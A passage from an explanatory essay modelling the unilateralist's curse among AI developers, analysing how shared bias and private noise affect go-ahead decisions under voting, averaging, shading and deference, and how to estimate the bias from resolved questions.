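The fall in the second column follows from Slepian's inequality and doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen. The inequality originated in *The One-Sided Barrier Problem for Gaussian Noise* (1962), a study of how long a randomly varying signal stays on one side of its average. *Partial stochastic dominance for the multivariate Gaussian distribution* (Turner and Whitehead, 2014) states the version needed here. Suppose two sets of jointly normal variables have the same means and variances, and every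 correlation in the second set is at least as high as in the first. Then, for any list of ceilings, the second set is at least as likely to stay below all of them. If the variables are the developers' estimates and every ceiling is zero, staying below all of them means that everyone holds back. Higher correlation therefore can't make it more likely that someone goes ahead.

The inequality holds even when the correlations differ. If two developers start using the same outside evaluator and their errors become more alike, the chance of a go-ahead falls or stays the same, even if nothing changes for the other three. The inequality also holds when developers have different ceilings, so more closely correlated errors still can't raise the chance of a go-ahead when some companies demand more evidence of safety than others.

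How much correlation reduces the chance depends on the size of the group. Statisticians use the same calculation to find the chance that at least one of many tests looks positive when there is nothing to find. *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution* (Das and Bhandari, 2019) derives the integral above for that problem and reports simulations with batches of 10,000 tests. In one set-up, each test had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false positive. At least one false positive appeared in 9.4% of batches when the tests were independent, in 1.9% at ρ = 0.5 and in 0.05% at ρ = 0.9. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removed about four-fifths of the risk, compared with less than a third for the five developers.

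Das and Bhandari also prove that, in very large groups whose members are each very unlikely to err, the risk lies below a straight line drawn between its values at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. With five developers in the base case, it lies above the line. At ρ = 0.5, the line is at 36.9% and the actual risk is 41.4%. About three-fifths of the total reduction in risk comes after ρ passes 0.5, so moderate correlation gives only modest protection against the curse when there are a handful of developers.

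All this assumes that shared error replaces private error. Suppose instead that σ stays at 1 and a random shared error of the same size is added, so that ρ is again 0.5. At V = −1, the chance of a wrongful go-ahead falls only slightly, from 57.8% to 55.1%, because shared pessimism lowers it slightly more than shared optimism raises it. At V = −2, the chance more than doubles, from 10.9% to 24.2%, so a shared error that raises ρ doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. Without shared error, the field seldom goes ahead with such a harmful step, so shared pessimism can lower the chance only a little, while shared optimism can raise it a lot.

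### Fewer go-ahead decisions, but more unanimous ones

Correlation between the developers' errors makes a wrongful go-ahead less likely, although no developer's judgment becomes more accurate. Each of the five developers wrongly favors the step 15.9% of the time, so on average 0.79 of them favor it in any one decision, whatever the value of ρ. When errors are correlated, these mistakes are concentrated in fewer decisions than when errors are independent. Because a single mistake is enough to cause a go-ahead, fewer decisions then end in one, but those that do have more developers wrong at once, on average.

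In the base case, all five developers support about one wrongful go-ahead in 5,800. The figure rises to one in 28 at ρ = 0.5 and more than one in six at ρ = 0.8. Slepian's inequality also helps explain this, because with all the signs reversed it implies that higher correlation, with the variances fixed, makes it more likely that every variable exceeds its threshold. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) uses the inequality in this form. Higher correlation therefore makes a go-ahead rarer but unanimous support for a harmful step more common.

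A step of exactly zero value shows how strong the effect can be, and at ρ = 0.5 the calculation needs no integral. All five developers favor the step if Z + u_i is above zero for each of them, which means that −Z is smaller than every u_i. Since −Z and the five u_i are six independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the smallest. All five developers favor the step one time in six, compared with one time in 32 if their errors were independent. For twenty developers, the chances are one in 21 and about one in a million.

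If more than half of the error is shared, unanimity becomes even less informative. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) proves that for ρ above 0.5, the chance that all N variables are positive shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(1 − 1/ρ), apart from a factor that changes very slowly. At ρ = 0.8 the exponent is −0.25, so having sixteen times as many developers would only about halve the chance that they all favor a worthless step. Agreement among eighty companies would therefore not be much stronger evidence that a step is worthwhile than agreement among five.

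Correlation also lowers the most optimistic developer's expected error. The shared part of the error averages zero and affects everyone equally, so this expected error is √(1 − ρ) × m_N. For five developers, it is 1.16 at ρ = 0, 0.82 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.52 at ρ = 0.8. In the base case, the highest estimate averages +0.16 when errors are independent and −0.18 when half their variance is shared. The second average is correctly negative, but at least one developer still goes ahead 41.4% of the time.

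### What fat-tailed noise changes

Real errors may not follow a normal distribution. A team may usually judge its systems fairly well but occasionally misread them completely. Such errors have fat tails, meaning that very large ones are much more common than in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

Suppose each developer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in 80% of decisions and 2 in the other 20%. The overall variance is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, as in the base case. If the noisier decisions occur independently across developers, the chance that at least one of five developers wrongly goes ahead is as follows.

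| True value of the step (V) | Normal noise | Usually small, sometimes large noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 57.8% | 34.1% |
| −2 | 10.9% | 14.9% |
| −3 | 0.7% | 6.5% |

Compared with a normal distribution, fat tails make moderately harmful steps less likely to go ahead, because most errors are smaller. But they make very harmful steps more likely to go ahead, about ten times as likely at V = −3. The gap widens with a still fatter tail. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, gives a 1.5% chance at V = −4, where the normal distribution gives 0.016%. Using the normal formula to dismiss the risk of a catastrophic release therefore means relying on the part of the curve where data are scarcest.

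The break-even between shared bias and the curse is sturdier. If the noise is independent and has a finite standard deviation σ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (a general limit on how large an average of products can be) shows that the expected highest draw can't exceed

σ × (N − 1)/√(2N − 1)

whatever the shape of the distribution. Papadatos (2014), in *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information*, traces limits of this kind for the range back to 1947 and extends them to dependent variables. For five developers the formula gives 1.33σ, so fat tails can raise the break-even from 1.16σ to 1.33σ at most. For twenty developers the normal value is 1.87σ and the limit is 3.04σ, which leaves much more room for the shape of the noise to matter.

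Even this limit fails when the tails are extremely fat. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve, but its tails are so fat that it has no mean or variance, and neither does the highest or lowest of five draws from it. Wu and Tong found that a widely used Python library returned −56.6 as the mean of the lowest of five Cauchy draws, without a warning. The chance that someone goes ahead can still be calculated, because it depends only on the probability that a single developer holds back, so a modeler who suspects extreme tails should work with that chance.

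Slepian's inequality is a theorem about normal variables, and it can fail for others. Suppose the noise is again usually small and sometimes large, but is now large for all five developers in the same decisions, perhaps because the system is unlike any they have tested before. At V = −1, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 10.9% in the four decisions out of five with small noise, and 84.2% in the fifth. The overall chance is 25.5%, compared with 34.1% when large noise struck each developer independently. Each developer's error distribution is the same in both cases, and the correlation is zero in both. When developers tend to make large errors at the same time, though not in the same direction, ρ does not measure this connection. The multivariate t distribution, which *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures* handles with a second integral,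 allows for such a connection by giving all the variables a common random scale.

The shared error B can also have fat tails. For example, suppose a hidden danger gives B a value of 3 in one decision out of ten and B is zero in the rest, with σ = 1 and V = −1. When the danger is present, each developer favors the step 97.7% of the time, and all five favor it 89% of the time. Unanimous mistakes occur in 8.9% of all decisions, compared with only 4.6% if B followed a bell curve with the same average and variance. The developers' errors would look entirely independent in the nine decisions out of ten without the danger, so a short record could easily contain no sign of the shared error.

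## Checking which errors voting, deference and caution remove

Under the naive rule, the highest estimate determines the outcome. Most remedies for the curse replace the highest estimate with another summary of the developers' views, such as the average, the median or one chosen developer's estimate. If a shared bias raises every estimate by c, it also raises each of these summaries by c, which limits how well these remedies can correct for it.

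For a weighted average, write x_i for the estimates and w_i for the weights, which add up to one. Then

sum of w_i(x_i + c) = (sum of w_i x_i) + c

The plain average gives every developer equal weight, and following a single delegate gives one developer all the weight. Other summaries use the estimate at a particular rank, such as the highest, the median or the lowest. Adding c to every estimate doesn't change their order, so the same developer stays in the middle and the median rises by c.

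Now write g for any summary of this kind. Each estimate is V + B + e_i, and V + B is the same for every developer, so

g(X_1, …, X_N) = V + B + g(e_1, …, e_N)

A good choice of g can shrink the last term, which contains all the private noise, but no choice of g changes B. The result applies to votes too, because a majority of five developers favors a step exactly when the median estimate is above zero, and all five favor it exactly when the lowest estimate is above zero. Under any of these rules, developers with shared bias B treat a step worth V as unbiased developers would treat a step worth V + B.

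The group can address this by requiring the summary to exceed some threshold above zero, which offsets a positive bias, or by using information other than the developers' own estimates.

### What perfect pooling gets wrong

If pooling removes all private noise, the group acts whenever V + B is above zero. When B is positive, the group wrongly goes ahead if V lies between −B and zero, and decides correctly otherwise. With a bias of 1, for example, it approves a step worth −0.5 but rejects one worth −1.5. When B is negative, the group never approves a harmful step but rejects good ones worth less than the size of the bias.

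Perfect pooling therefore limits the damage, since no approved step can be worse than −B. The remaining damage depends on how many steps have values between −B and 0. In their calculations of how cautious agents should be, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the values of possible steps follow a standard normal distribution. On that assumption, a perfectly pooled field with a bias of 0.5 wrongly approves 19% of all the steps it considers, at an average loss of 0.05 per step considered. A bias of 1 raises the share to 34% and the loss to 0.16. The loss more than triples because a field with a larger bias approves more harmful steps, including worse ones. Five unbiased developers with σ = 1 who follow the naive rule lose 0.19 per step considered. A perfectly pooled field would need a shared bias of about 1.13 to lose as much.

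Five developers can't remove their noise completely. The next table compares six rules when σ = 1. The first four numeric columns give the chance that a harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead, and the last gives the chance that unbiased developers block a good one (V = +1). Under "shading", each developer acts alone, but only if its own estimate is above 1.13.

| Rule | B = 0 | B = 0.5 | B = 1 | B = 1.5 | Good step blocked (B = 0) |
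| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive rule | 57.8% | 84.2% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 0.01% |
| Shading | 8.0% | 23.3% | 49.9% | 78.5% | 5.1% |
| One delegate decides | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50% | 69.1% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 17.5% | 50% | 82.5% | 3.1% |
| Average estimate | 1.3% | 13.2% | 50% | 86.8% | 1.3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 15.8% | 57.8% |

Every remedy stops the harmful step more often than the naive rule does, whatever the bias. But the ranking of the delegate, the vote and the average reverses when B passes 1. When B is below 1, the typical developer correctly opposes the step, so the average does best because it removes the most noise. When B is above 1, the typical developer is wrong, and only noise can produce a correct verdict. With B = 1.5, a single delegate is wrong 69.1% of the time and the average of all five is wrong 86.8% of the time. Adding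 voters would raise the error rate further, because the jury theorem implies that larger groups are wrong more often when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Deliberation, votes and delegates

Bostrom and colleagues first propose that agents share their data and reasoning. A note in their working paper equates the best joint estimate with the plain average of the individual estimates, which is right if the errors are independent and everyone is equally reliable. In the base case, averaging cuts the chance of a wrongful go-ahead from 57.8% to 1.3%. The 2016 paper lists several obstacles. Communication takes time, the parties may not know who the others are, and sharing the information may itself be the dangerous step. People who have seen all the same facts may still disagree.

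The paper cites a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that fully rational agents must reach the same conclusion if they start from identical beliefs and each one's conclusion is common knowledge among them. Agreement would end the curse, because no outlier would be left to act alone, but the conclusion could still be wrong. If the developers all start from the same mistaken belief about how dangerous such systems are, that mistake is part of the shared bias B, and they will agree on a biased answer.

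Deliberation can nevertheless remove an error that most developers share, which averaging can't, provided that one participant has the missing evidence. Suppose that four developers have overlooked a danger and the fifth has run a test that reveals it. Averaging would give the fifth developer's estimate only one-fifth of the weight, but in a discussion the other four can examine the test and fully correct their own estimates.

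Majority voting is easier to organize than full deliberation, and it gives an extreme estimate no more weight than any other. In the base case, a majority of five wrongly favors the step 3.1% of the time if errors are independent. This rises to 10.6% if half of the error variance is shared (ρ = 0.5) and to 15.9% if all of it is. Adding voters helps only up to a point, because it cancels private errors but not the shared one. With very many voters, the majority is wrong whenever the shared error exceeds 1. At ρ = 0.5 the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.71, so this happens 7.9% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues, citing a 1992 paper by Krishna Ladha, note that majority voting can tolerate some correlation. Here the majority does still beat a single developer under some correlation, but its advantage shrinks as ρ rises.

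A vote also has to bind everyone. If errors are independent and four developers accept the result but the fifth acts on its own estimate regardless, the chance of a wrongful go-ahead rises from 3.1% to 17.0%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one of five nations wants a vote on a geoengineering project but intends to proceed whatever the outcome. They suggest that the other four might fairly exclude that nation from the vote, partly to give nations a reason to comply.

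Under another of their rules, which requires no meeting, the tallest person able to take the step decides and everyone else stays out. They offer it mainly to show that even an arbitrary choice of decider would remove the curse. The chance of wrongly going ahead falls to 15.9%, the same as for a lone developer, and correlation between estimates makes no difference because only one estimate counts. The rule removes none of that developer's private noise and none of the shared bias.

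Developers could also imagine a vote instead of holding one, and act only if they think a majority would be in favor. This works well if they can predict one another's views. But a developer that has only its own estimate would expect the others to agree with it, so it would act whenever that estimate was positive, as it would under the naive rule. Bostrom and colleagues expect an imagined vote to help even when predictions are poor, as long as the most optimistic agents realize that they are unusually optimistic.

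### How many independent opinions a field is worth

The way correlation weakens pooling has a compact formula. Take N errors, each with variance 1 and with correlation ρ between any two. Averaging leaves the shared part untouched and divides the private part by N, so the variance of the average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N = (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

The average of n independent errors would have variance 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, which is how many independent estimates the correlated ones are worth when averaged:

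effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Five developers are worth 5 independent ones at ρ = 0, 1.7 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.2 at ρ = 0.8. As N grows, the equivalent number of independent developers approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 even a thousand developers would be worth fewer than two independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that, for jointly normal errors, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derives upper limits on how precise such a set can be.

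In a recent example, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models from seven model families as judges. The models answered 1,000 questions about how pairs of sentences relate, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people on each question. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The first five judges accounted for 90% of that figure, and adding any number of similar judges would raise it to at most 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

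Kohli tried combining the votes by giving more accurate judges more weight, and by using a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' actual performance and what independent judges would achieve, even with access to the correct answers. Part of the shared error was a bias toward the label "contradiction". It was the right label for 16.5% of the questions, but wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the mistakes on questions that all nine judges got wrong. Because the right answer was whichever label most people chose, some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

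The effective number applies to averaging and understates how many developers matter for the curse. At ρ = 0.5, five developers under the naive rule wrongly go ahead 41.4% of the time, about as often as three independent developers would. But averaging their five views is only as accurate as averaging 1.7 independent ones, so correlation reduces the benefit of pooling more than it reduces the risk that one developer acts alone.

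Like ρ itself, the effective number takes no account of a bias that is the same in every decision.

### Caution without communication

Developers who don't talk to one another can still allow for the curse by shading, which means acting only when their estimate exceeds a threshold above zero. The idea comes from auctions, where a sensible bidder asks what the item is probably worth if its own bid is the highest. A developer can likewise ask what the step is probably worth if no other developer wants to take it.

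Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold T for a group in which everyone uses the same one. Writing p(V) for the density of possible values before anyone has seen evidence, T should maximize

∫ V × p(V) × (1 − F(T − V)^N) dV

The last factor is the chance that at least one developer's estimate exceeds T when the true value is V. The integral is therefore the average value across all steps, counting those that do not go ahead as zero. When V and the private errors are both standard normal, the best threshold is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four. Extending the calculation to five gives about 1.13.

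With four developers and a threshold of 1, a step worth −1 goes ahead 8.8% of the time, down from 49.9% under the naive rule. The price is that four unbiased developers miss a step worth +1 in one case out of 16. But suppose that the field has a shared bias of 1. Developer i now acts if

−1 + 1 + e_i > 1

which is to say, if e_i is above 1. This is exactly the condition under which it would act with no bias and no shading, so the chance of a wrongful go-ahead is back to 49.9%. The bias has used up the whole safety margin.

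Shading can correct shared bias, which averaging can't, but only if developers know the size of the bias. They could then add it to the threshold and recover the full benefit. Guessing too high would make them block more good steps, and so would using a threshold meant for independent errors when the errors are shared. If four developers always made the same error, there would be no curse to correct, and a threshold of 1 would block a step worth +1 half the time, compared with 15.9% of the time at a threshold of 0.

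Some people argue that rational developers wouldn't suffer from the curse in its original form. Their reasoning comes from a 1998 analysis of jury voting by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five developers privately receives a signal that is right 75% of the time. A developer with a favorable signal knows that its choice matters only if none of the others acts. If each of the others would act on a favorable signal, their inaction means that all four received unfavorable ones. With one favorable signal and four unfavorable ones, the chance that the step is good is one in 28, so the developer should hold back.

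If everyone reasoned this way, though, nobody would act, and developers could no longer learn anything about the others' signals from their inaction. A developer with a favorable signal would then have good reason to act. The solution is for each developer to act on a favorable signal with a probability of 0.43, given these numbers. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point in a note about agents who see a red or green light, where acting on every green light is worse than acting on only some of them.

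When the step is bad, these rational developers go ahead 43.3% of the time, compared with 76.3% under the naive rule. Their error rate stays near 42% however large the group becomes, whereas under the naive rule error becomes almost certain. A majority vote, which requires the developers to communicate, would do much better, with an error rate of 10.4%.

The argument also depends on independent signals, since the others' inaction is informative only if each has looked at separate evidence. If a blind spot in everyone's tests gives all five a favorable signal about a bad step, each still acts with probability 0.43, and the chance that at least one acts is 93.9%. Developers who suspected such a blind spot could allow for it in their calculations, but they would need some idea of how common blind spots are.

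*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested how cautious people are in practice, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and laypeople played games for money. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might know more, so they usually acted too often. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

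One of the games shows how group size matters. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer re-creation of the experiment, one of two boxes holds a prize. The group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member receives an independent hint with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%, and decides in advance how reliable a hint must be before acting on it. According to formulas Baldava fitted to the experiment's results, people in groups of three demanded about 76% when playing for one cent, close to the optimum of 75%, and about 80% when playing for one dollar. In a group of 50 the optimum rises to about 97%, but people playing for one cent still demanded only about 77%.

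These results are mildly reassuring about a handful of frontier developers who know what is at stake, but worrying about a capability that dozens of companies have. They apply only to private noise, because the hints in the box game were independent by design. The caution people showed in that game is therefore not evidence of how they would handle an error they all shared.

### Where shared bias can be caught

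If all five developers must agree, the decision depends on the lowest estimate, which on average is 1.16σ below V + B. That offsets part of a positive bias. With B = 1.5, the harmful step goes ahead 15.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% under a majority vote. But when the developers are unbiased, the rule also blocks a step worth +1 in 57.8% of cases. This is the curse in reverse, because any one developer can block a good project by underrating it. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

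Unanimity also protects against shared bias only when the developers disagree enough. If private noise falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance that all five favor the harmful step rises from 15.8% to 42.2%, and at 0.25 it is 89.1%. Giving every developer a veto therefore stops very little in a field that has reduced its noise. The group could instead act only when its average estimate is above 1. The harmful step then goes ahead 13.2% of the time with B = 1.5, and an unbiased field blocks the good step 50% of the time. Both error rates are lower than under unanimity, so the benefit comes from the higher standard, and the individual veto mostly adds noise.

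Voting can reduce biases that differ between developers. Bostrom and colleagues expect a majority vote to reduce systematic bias provided that individual biases, the constant leanings a_i in the model, are "at least partially independent of one another". If one company consistently overrates projects by 1 and another underrates them by 1, the two leanings cancel in an average. But if leanings vary around +0.8, an average over many companies still leaves a bias of 0.8. This common part belongs in B by definition, and the condition in the 2016 paper excludes it.

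Who votes may matter more than how the group counts the votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents lack the capacity to take a step only because they judged it a bad idea long ago. Suppose ten companies have lasting leanings towards proceeding that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and only the five most optimistic build frontier systems. Those five lean towards proceeding by 0.74 on average, so a vote among them is biased even though the original ten had no average bias. Widening the vote to all ten would remove that bias.

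Outsiders may know less than developers but may make different mistakes. If five developers have σ = 1 and a shared bias of 0.5, and five outsiders have twice as much private noise but no shared bias, each group wrongly approves the base-case step 13.2% of the time when it judges by its average estimate. If the developers' bias rises to 1, they are wrong 50% of the time, while the outsiders' error rate stays at 13.2%. With a bias of 1.5, the developers are wrong 86.8% of the time, but adding five unbiased outsiders who are as noisy as the developers cuts this to 21.5%.

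Outsiders help only if they are free of the developers' bias. A regulator that relies on the developers' own test results would repeat any error caused by gaps in those tests. Outsiders may also be unable to see the relevant evidence. In the working paper's example, experts know how to make HIV spread through the air but can't ask the public whether to publish the method, because asking would reveal it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts could instead imagine how people would vote if they had the information.

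Deferring to existing institutions, another remedy in the 2016 paper, raises the same issue. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that this may sometimes mean deferring to biased procedures, and that national laws can move the curse to the level of countries, since the country that views a step most favorably is the most likely to allow it. Sometimes people can create a new institution instead. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Such a pause immediately stops outliers from going ahead, and it can also reduce shared bias if new evidence arrives during the pause.

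Forecasting tournaments offer direct evidence on which methods reduce which errors. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* applies Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues' division of error into bias, noise and missing information to four years of geopolitical forecasts by thousands of people. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). For untrained forecasters a month before the outcome, averaging the probabilities improved the score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information, because noise near zero or one can only pull an average towards the middle. Averaging on the probit scale avoided that problem and left bias roughly unchanged, as the shift proof would suggest.

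Two methods that needed no record of past performance also reduced bias. One was a Bayesian method that tries to separate noise from differences in information. It typically pushes the average away from a starting point, here 50%, which helped because the forecasters' estimates were too close to 50%. The same push could make estimates of AI risk worse. If developers put the risk of catastrophe at 1% when the evidence supports 3%, pushing their estimate further from 50% would lower it even more. A method of this kind reduces a shared bias only if it pushes the average toward what the evidence supports.

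The other was a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Markets reduced noise and bias and drew in more information, and they improved accuracy more than any other method that needed no past record. Traders profit by correcting a price they think is wrong, so a few people who recognize a shared mistake can have more influence than they would in a vote. This requires that someone recognize the mistake and that the contract pay out in time to matter. The analysis covered only questions that were open for at most 180 days, and a contract on human extinction could not reward traders for predicting it, because no one would be alive to collect.

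Satopää and colleagues could correct bias directly because they had past outcomes. Their recalibration method takes the crowd's average forecast on the probit scale and uses earlier results to fit two numbers, one that shifts the average up or down and one that stretches it. In a method that combined recalibration with extra weight for recent forecasts and better forecasters, recalibration accounted for nearly all of the reduction in bias. It sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before the outcome, probably because it was fitted to chance patterns. AI developers could do the equivalent by measuring how far they have overrated past steps and subtracting that amount, but this requires a record of estimates and outcomes and a bias that doesn't change much over time.

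### Independent thinking and the case against conformity

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against a general principle of conformity. It cites people such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who did great good by acting against prevailing opinion, and says society already has many ways of punishing dissent. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, but say that its successes may be easier to remember than its failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

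In the model, too much deference to received opinion can appear as a negative shared bias, B. If a step is worth +1 and the field underrates it by 1, a majority vote blocks it half the time, while the naive rule blocks it only one time in 32, so unilateral action is a useful correction in this case. The case for conformity is strongest when the field is unbiased or somewhat too optimistic and the step would be hard to undo, such as publishing model weights.

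A comment on the essay raises a different objection. Suppose 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. Conforming to the majority would then mean counting the guru's opinion many times. Anything the guru favors would look like the will of the majority, and anything the guru opposes would look unilateral, even if the other 10% follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong.

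The objection is correct about simple vote counting. If three of five developers adopt the same outside evaluator's verdict and the other two judge independently, the evaluator decides every vote. The chance of a wrongful go-ahead in the base case is then 15.9%, compared with 3.1% when all five judge independently. Giving each independent source one vote (the evaluator and the two other developers) reduces it to 6.8%. This requires knowing who relied on whom, so developers who vote or pool their estimates should also disclose where those estimates came from.

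The comment's own solution is that people should form their own views but combine many views before taking important actions, or "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Bostrom and colleagues have a similar slogan for deferring to a group, "comply in action, defy in thought". If developers conform in their beliefs before they vote, private errors become shared ones, which the vote can't remove.

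Developers who ignore these dependencies will also trust a unanimous vote too much. Suppose a step is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1 and all five developers favor it. If their errors are independent, the chance that the step is harmful is about one in 4,200. At ρ = 0.5 it is about one in 40, and at ρ = 0.8 about one in 14. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes the same point about people who consult several AI models, and cites experiments in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

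## Measuring shared bias and private noise from past estimates

Which remedy suits AI developers depends on the sizes of B and σ, but the developers' current estimates of a step reveal only σ. To see why, write X̄ for the average of the N estimates and ē for the average private error, and subtract the average from each estimate:

X_i − X̄ = (V + B + e_i) − (V + B + ē) = e_i − ē

V and B drop out. The sample variance of the estimates,

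s² = sum of (X_i − X̄)² / (N − 1)

therefore equals σ² on average, whatever V and B may be. Adding 3 to every estimate would leave it exactly the same.

Only the average depends on B, and it depends on V just as much:

X̄ = V + B + ē

The average of the developers' estimates is an estimate of V + B, with a standard error of σ/√N. In the invented case with V = −1 and B = 0.6, V + B is −0.4, and the five estimates average −0.5 with a standard error of 0.33. With a thousand developers, the average would be very close to V + B but would not show how much of that sum is bias.

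An analyst can split the sum into V and B only by using beliefs from outside the estimates. Suppose that, before seeing any estimates, the analyst thinks V and B are independent and normally distributed around zero, each with a variance of 1. The best guess is then to assign half of the sum to each. The analyst's uncertainty about V, measured as a variance, can't fall below 0.5, however many developers report estimates.

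Close agreement is thus evidence that private noise is small, but in the model it is not evidence about shared bias. In practice, agreement would be mildly reassuring about bias if hard questions tended to produce both wide disagreement and a large common error, but data on expert panels offer little support for this. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' judgments with the true values and concluded that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs.

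The error margin a developer gives for its own estimate doesn't reveal B either. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden (1961) observed that a laboratory often bases its stated error on a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series shows how much results vary between runs, but a flaw in the apparatus can shift every run equally. Similarly, rerunning a developer's tests any number of times wouldn't fix a gap in them.

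### Separating the errors with resolved questions

The procedure starts with estimates from several developers on many resolved questions. Ideally, the developers wrote them down before the answers were known and before seeing one another's figures. The analyst subtracts the true answer from each estimate, which leaves B + e_i. The questions should be framed so that a higher answer always means more danger. Otherwise a field that underrates every danger could look unbiased, because its errors would be positive on some questions and negative on others. Satopää and colleagues made a similar adjustment for geopolitical events, rescoring questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo.

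The next step is to put everything on one scale, here log-odds. With the same sign convention as before,

error = log-odds of the true answer − log-odds of the estimate

This works when the answer is a rate, such as the share of attempts in which outside testers get past a new model's safeguards. It fails when the answer is yes or no, because the log-odds are then infinite, but the analyst can group such questions. If a developer gave each of 100 dangerous events a probability of 5% and 12 of them happened, its error on the group is 0.95 in log-odds. The hidden-score model of Satopää and colleagues can handle yes-or-no outcomes without grouping.

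Finally, an analysis of variance splits the errors into parts. With N developers,

average bias = average of all the errors

σ² = sample variance among developers on each question, averaged over questions

var(B) = sample variance of the question averages − σ²/N

The last line subtracts σ²/N because each question average still contains some private noise, which would otherwise pass for shared error.

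Here is an invented panel of three developers and four questions. Each entry is an error in log-odds.

| Developer | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The average error is 0.8, so the developers typically understate the odds of danger by a factor of about 2.2. On question 1, the three errors lie 0.3 above, 0.3 below and at the question's average, which gives a sample variance of 0.09. Question 2 also gives 0.09 and the other two give 0.03 each, so σ², estimated as the average of the four, is 0.06. The four question averages have a sample variance of 0.133. Subtracting σ²/3, or 0.02, leaves 0.113 for var(B), and the error correlation ρ is 0.113/(0.113 + 0.06), or 0.65.

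The expected squared error of one estimate is the sum of three parts:

| Part of the error | Contribution | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average bias, squared | 0.64 | 79% |
| Shared error that varies by question | 0.113 | 14% |
| Private noise | 0.06 | 7% |

(The twelve squared errors in the panel average 0.78 instead of 0.81, because chance variation in the average bias slightly inflates its square.)

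An observer who doesn't know the true answers can see only the private noise, which accounts for about 7% of the total. Suppose the true answer to question 1 was 20% and the developers estimated 5.3%, 9.2% and 7.0%. The estimates are close together, which could reassure the observer, but all three are less than half the true figure.

If the bias stayed the same on later questions, correcting it would reduce error more than averaging the three estimates. Averaging would cut the private variance from 0.06 to 0.02 and the expected squared error by 5%. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds of every risk estimate to correct the bias would cut the expected squared error by 79%.

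Each developer in the panel averages exactly 0.8, so none shows a lasting leaning of its own. If the averages differed by more than chance would explain, a two-way analysis of variance could estimate these leanings as well.

Four questions are far too few for real use. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 1.4 for the average bias and from 0.07 to 0.97 for ρ. More developers would hardly help, because the standard error of the average bias with Q questions is

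√((var(B) + σ²/N)/Q)

which is 0.18 here. Even an unlimited number of developers would only lower it to 0.17, whereas sixteen questions instead of four would halve it to 0.09.

Bad luck can also look like shared error. If no evidence available at the time pointed to an event, every developer misses it and the miss counts toward B, even though nobody misjudged the evidence. Over many questions, such surprises tend to cancel out in the average bias, but they inflate var(B). Basing an answer on too few trials also inflates var(B), because every developer's error then includes the same measurement error. A rate of 12% measured in 100 trials has a sampling variance of about 0.095 in log-odds, nearly as large as the panel's entire var(B). The analyst should subtract this variance or choose questions with thousands of trials behind each answer.

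### Why one event is not enough

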